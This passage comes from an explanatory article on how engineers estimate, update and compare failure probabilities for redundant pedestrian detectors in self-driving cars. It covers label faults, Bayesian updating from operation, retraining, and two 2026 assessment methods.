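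Engineers may well be unable to trace every possible fault, but they can measure the effect of a fault they can describe. They can put it into a copy of the labels, train several detectors on that copy and count the misses on correctly labelled images, much as researchers have done with missing pedestrian boxes. This would supply the miss rates in the worked example and leave only the 5% to judgement. Audits of similar datasets could inform that figure. Experts who make many such estimates can also be tested by checking whether about one in twenty of the faults they rate at 5% turn out to be present.

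A team that cannot agree on a single probability can use a range. If *q* is the probability of the label fault, the chance that both detectors miss is

0.0001 + 0.0099*q*

This is about 0.0002 when *q* is 1% and about 0.0021 when *q* is 20%. A company that can tolerate 0.003 does not need to settle the argument about *q*. If its limit is 0.001, whether the risk is acceptable depends on *q*, so somebody should examine the labels.

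Often the team only needs to know which repair would help most. Suppose it can either remove any label fault or halve the backup's miss rate in the fault-free case, from 0.1 to 0.05. Removing the fault helps more whenever *q* is above about 0.5%, so experts who disagree about whether *q* is 5% or 20% should still choose the same repair.

Rankings are less reliable when the diagram is in doubt. Gansch and colleagues modelled two redundant sensors and ranked four conditions by how strongly each affected the chance that the system would miss an object. Occlusion, where something partly hides an object, ranked third in the fault tree. It ranked first in a Bayesian network that included the effects of dense traffic and small objects on occlusion, but heavy occlusion ranked last on one measure of purely causal effect. The data were invented, but the example shows that a team can agree on the basic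 numbers and still rank the conditions incorrectly.

#### Retraining

Retraining seems to make all these estimates obsolete. Kaindl and Kramer point out that IEC 61508, an established safety standard, includes a way to estimate software failure probabilities from past use, but only if the software has not changed at all. A retrained model does not meet that condition.

However, if engineers retrain both detectors on the same labels, any fault in those labels remains, so the company has no reason to change its 5%. But it does have to measure the miss rates again. If it also relabels the data, it has to revise the 5%.

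### Updating the estimate from operation

Once the detectors are in use, the company can revise its belief with Bayes' theorem. Suppose it observes *n* encounters without a double miss. The probability that the labels are faulty becomes

0.05 × 0.99ⁿ / (0.05 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.95 × 0.9999ⁿ)

This probability is 1.9% after 100 encounters and about 0.3% after 300. The 3/*n* rule gives a similar result, since 300 clean trials are just enough to make a rate of 0.01 implausible. But a clean record is evidence that the labels are sound only if the encounters include the kind of pedestrian the fault affects and somebody would notice any misses.

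*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes a method for updating such estimates separately for each situation, such as each combination of weather and time of day. The method is meant for data from components running in shadow mode or behind other safeguards. If the system estimates an 80% chance that it is raining, the method counts a failure as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather.

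Herd and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and a public driving dataset, not on a deployed fleet. Their detector found 65% of the people in the driving images overall, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. The method adds one success and one failure to the counts for each situation, so it estimated the detection rate in those conditions as (5 + 1)/(22 + 2), or 25%, with high uncertainty. An engineer who saw only the overall figure would have had no reason to restrict driving in fog.

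The method still depends on somebody choosing the right situations. If the company divides its data by weather but not by kind of pedestrian, the averages will hide failures to detect wheelchair users. Herd and colleagues avoid modelling the whole system in one Bayesian network because such a network is particularly difficult to build and maintain. They estimate each component separately and have yet to test how to combine the results.

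Evidence from before a change can also retain some value. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions in the same city. In this example, an assessor is 80% confident, for each season, that the chance of failure per driving scenario is at most one in 10,000, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. Many sets of initial beliefs fit these statements, and the method reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives.

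After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the summer failure rate is no more than one in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9%, but only about 120 more summer scenarios would have the same effect. Collecting still more winter data adds little, because the assessor's initial beliefs limit how much winter data can show about the summer failure rate.

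Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also count retraining as a change of context, but they keep the car's software fixed in their calculation and leave software changes to future work. To apply the method to a retrained detector, an assessor would have to justify believing that the new model is no worse than the old one. Weather records can support a similar belief about summer, but for a new model the assessor would need fresh tests.
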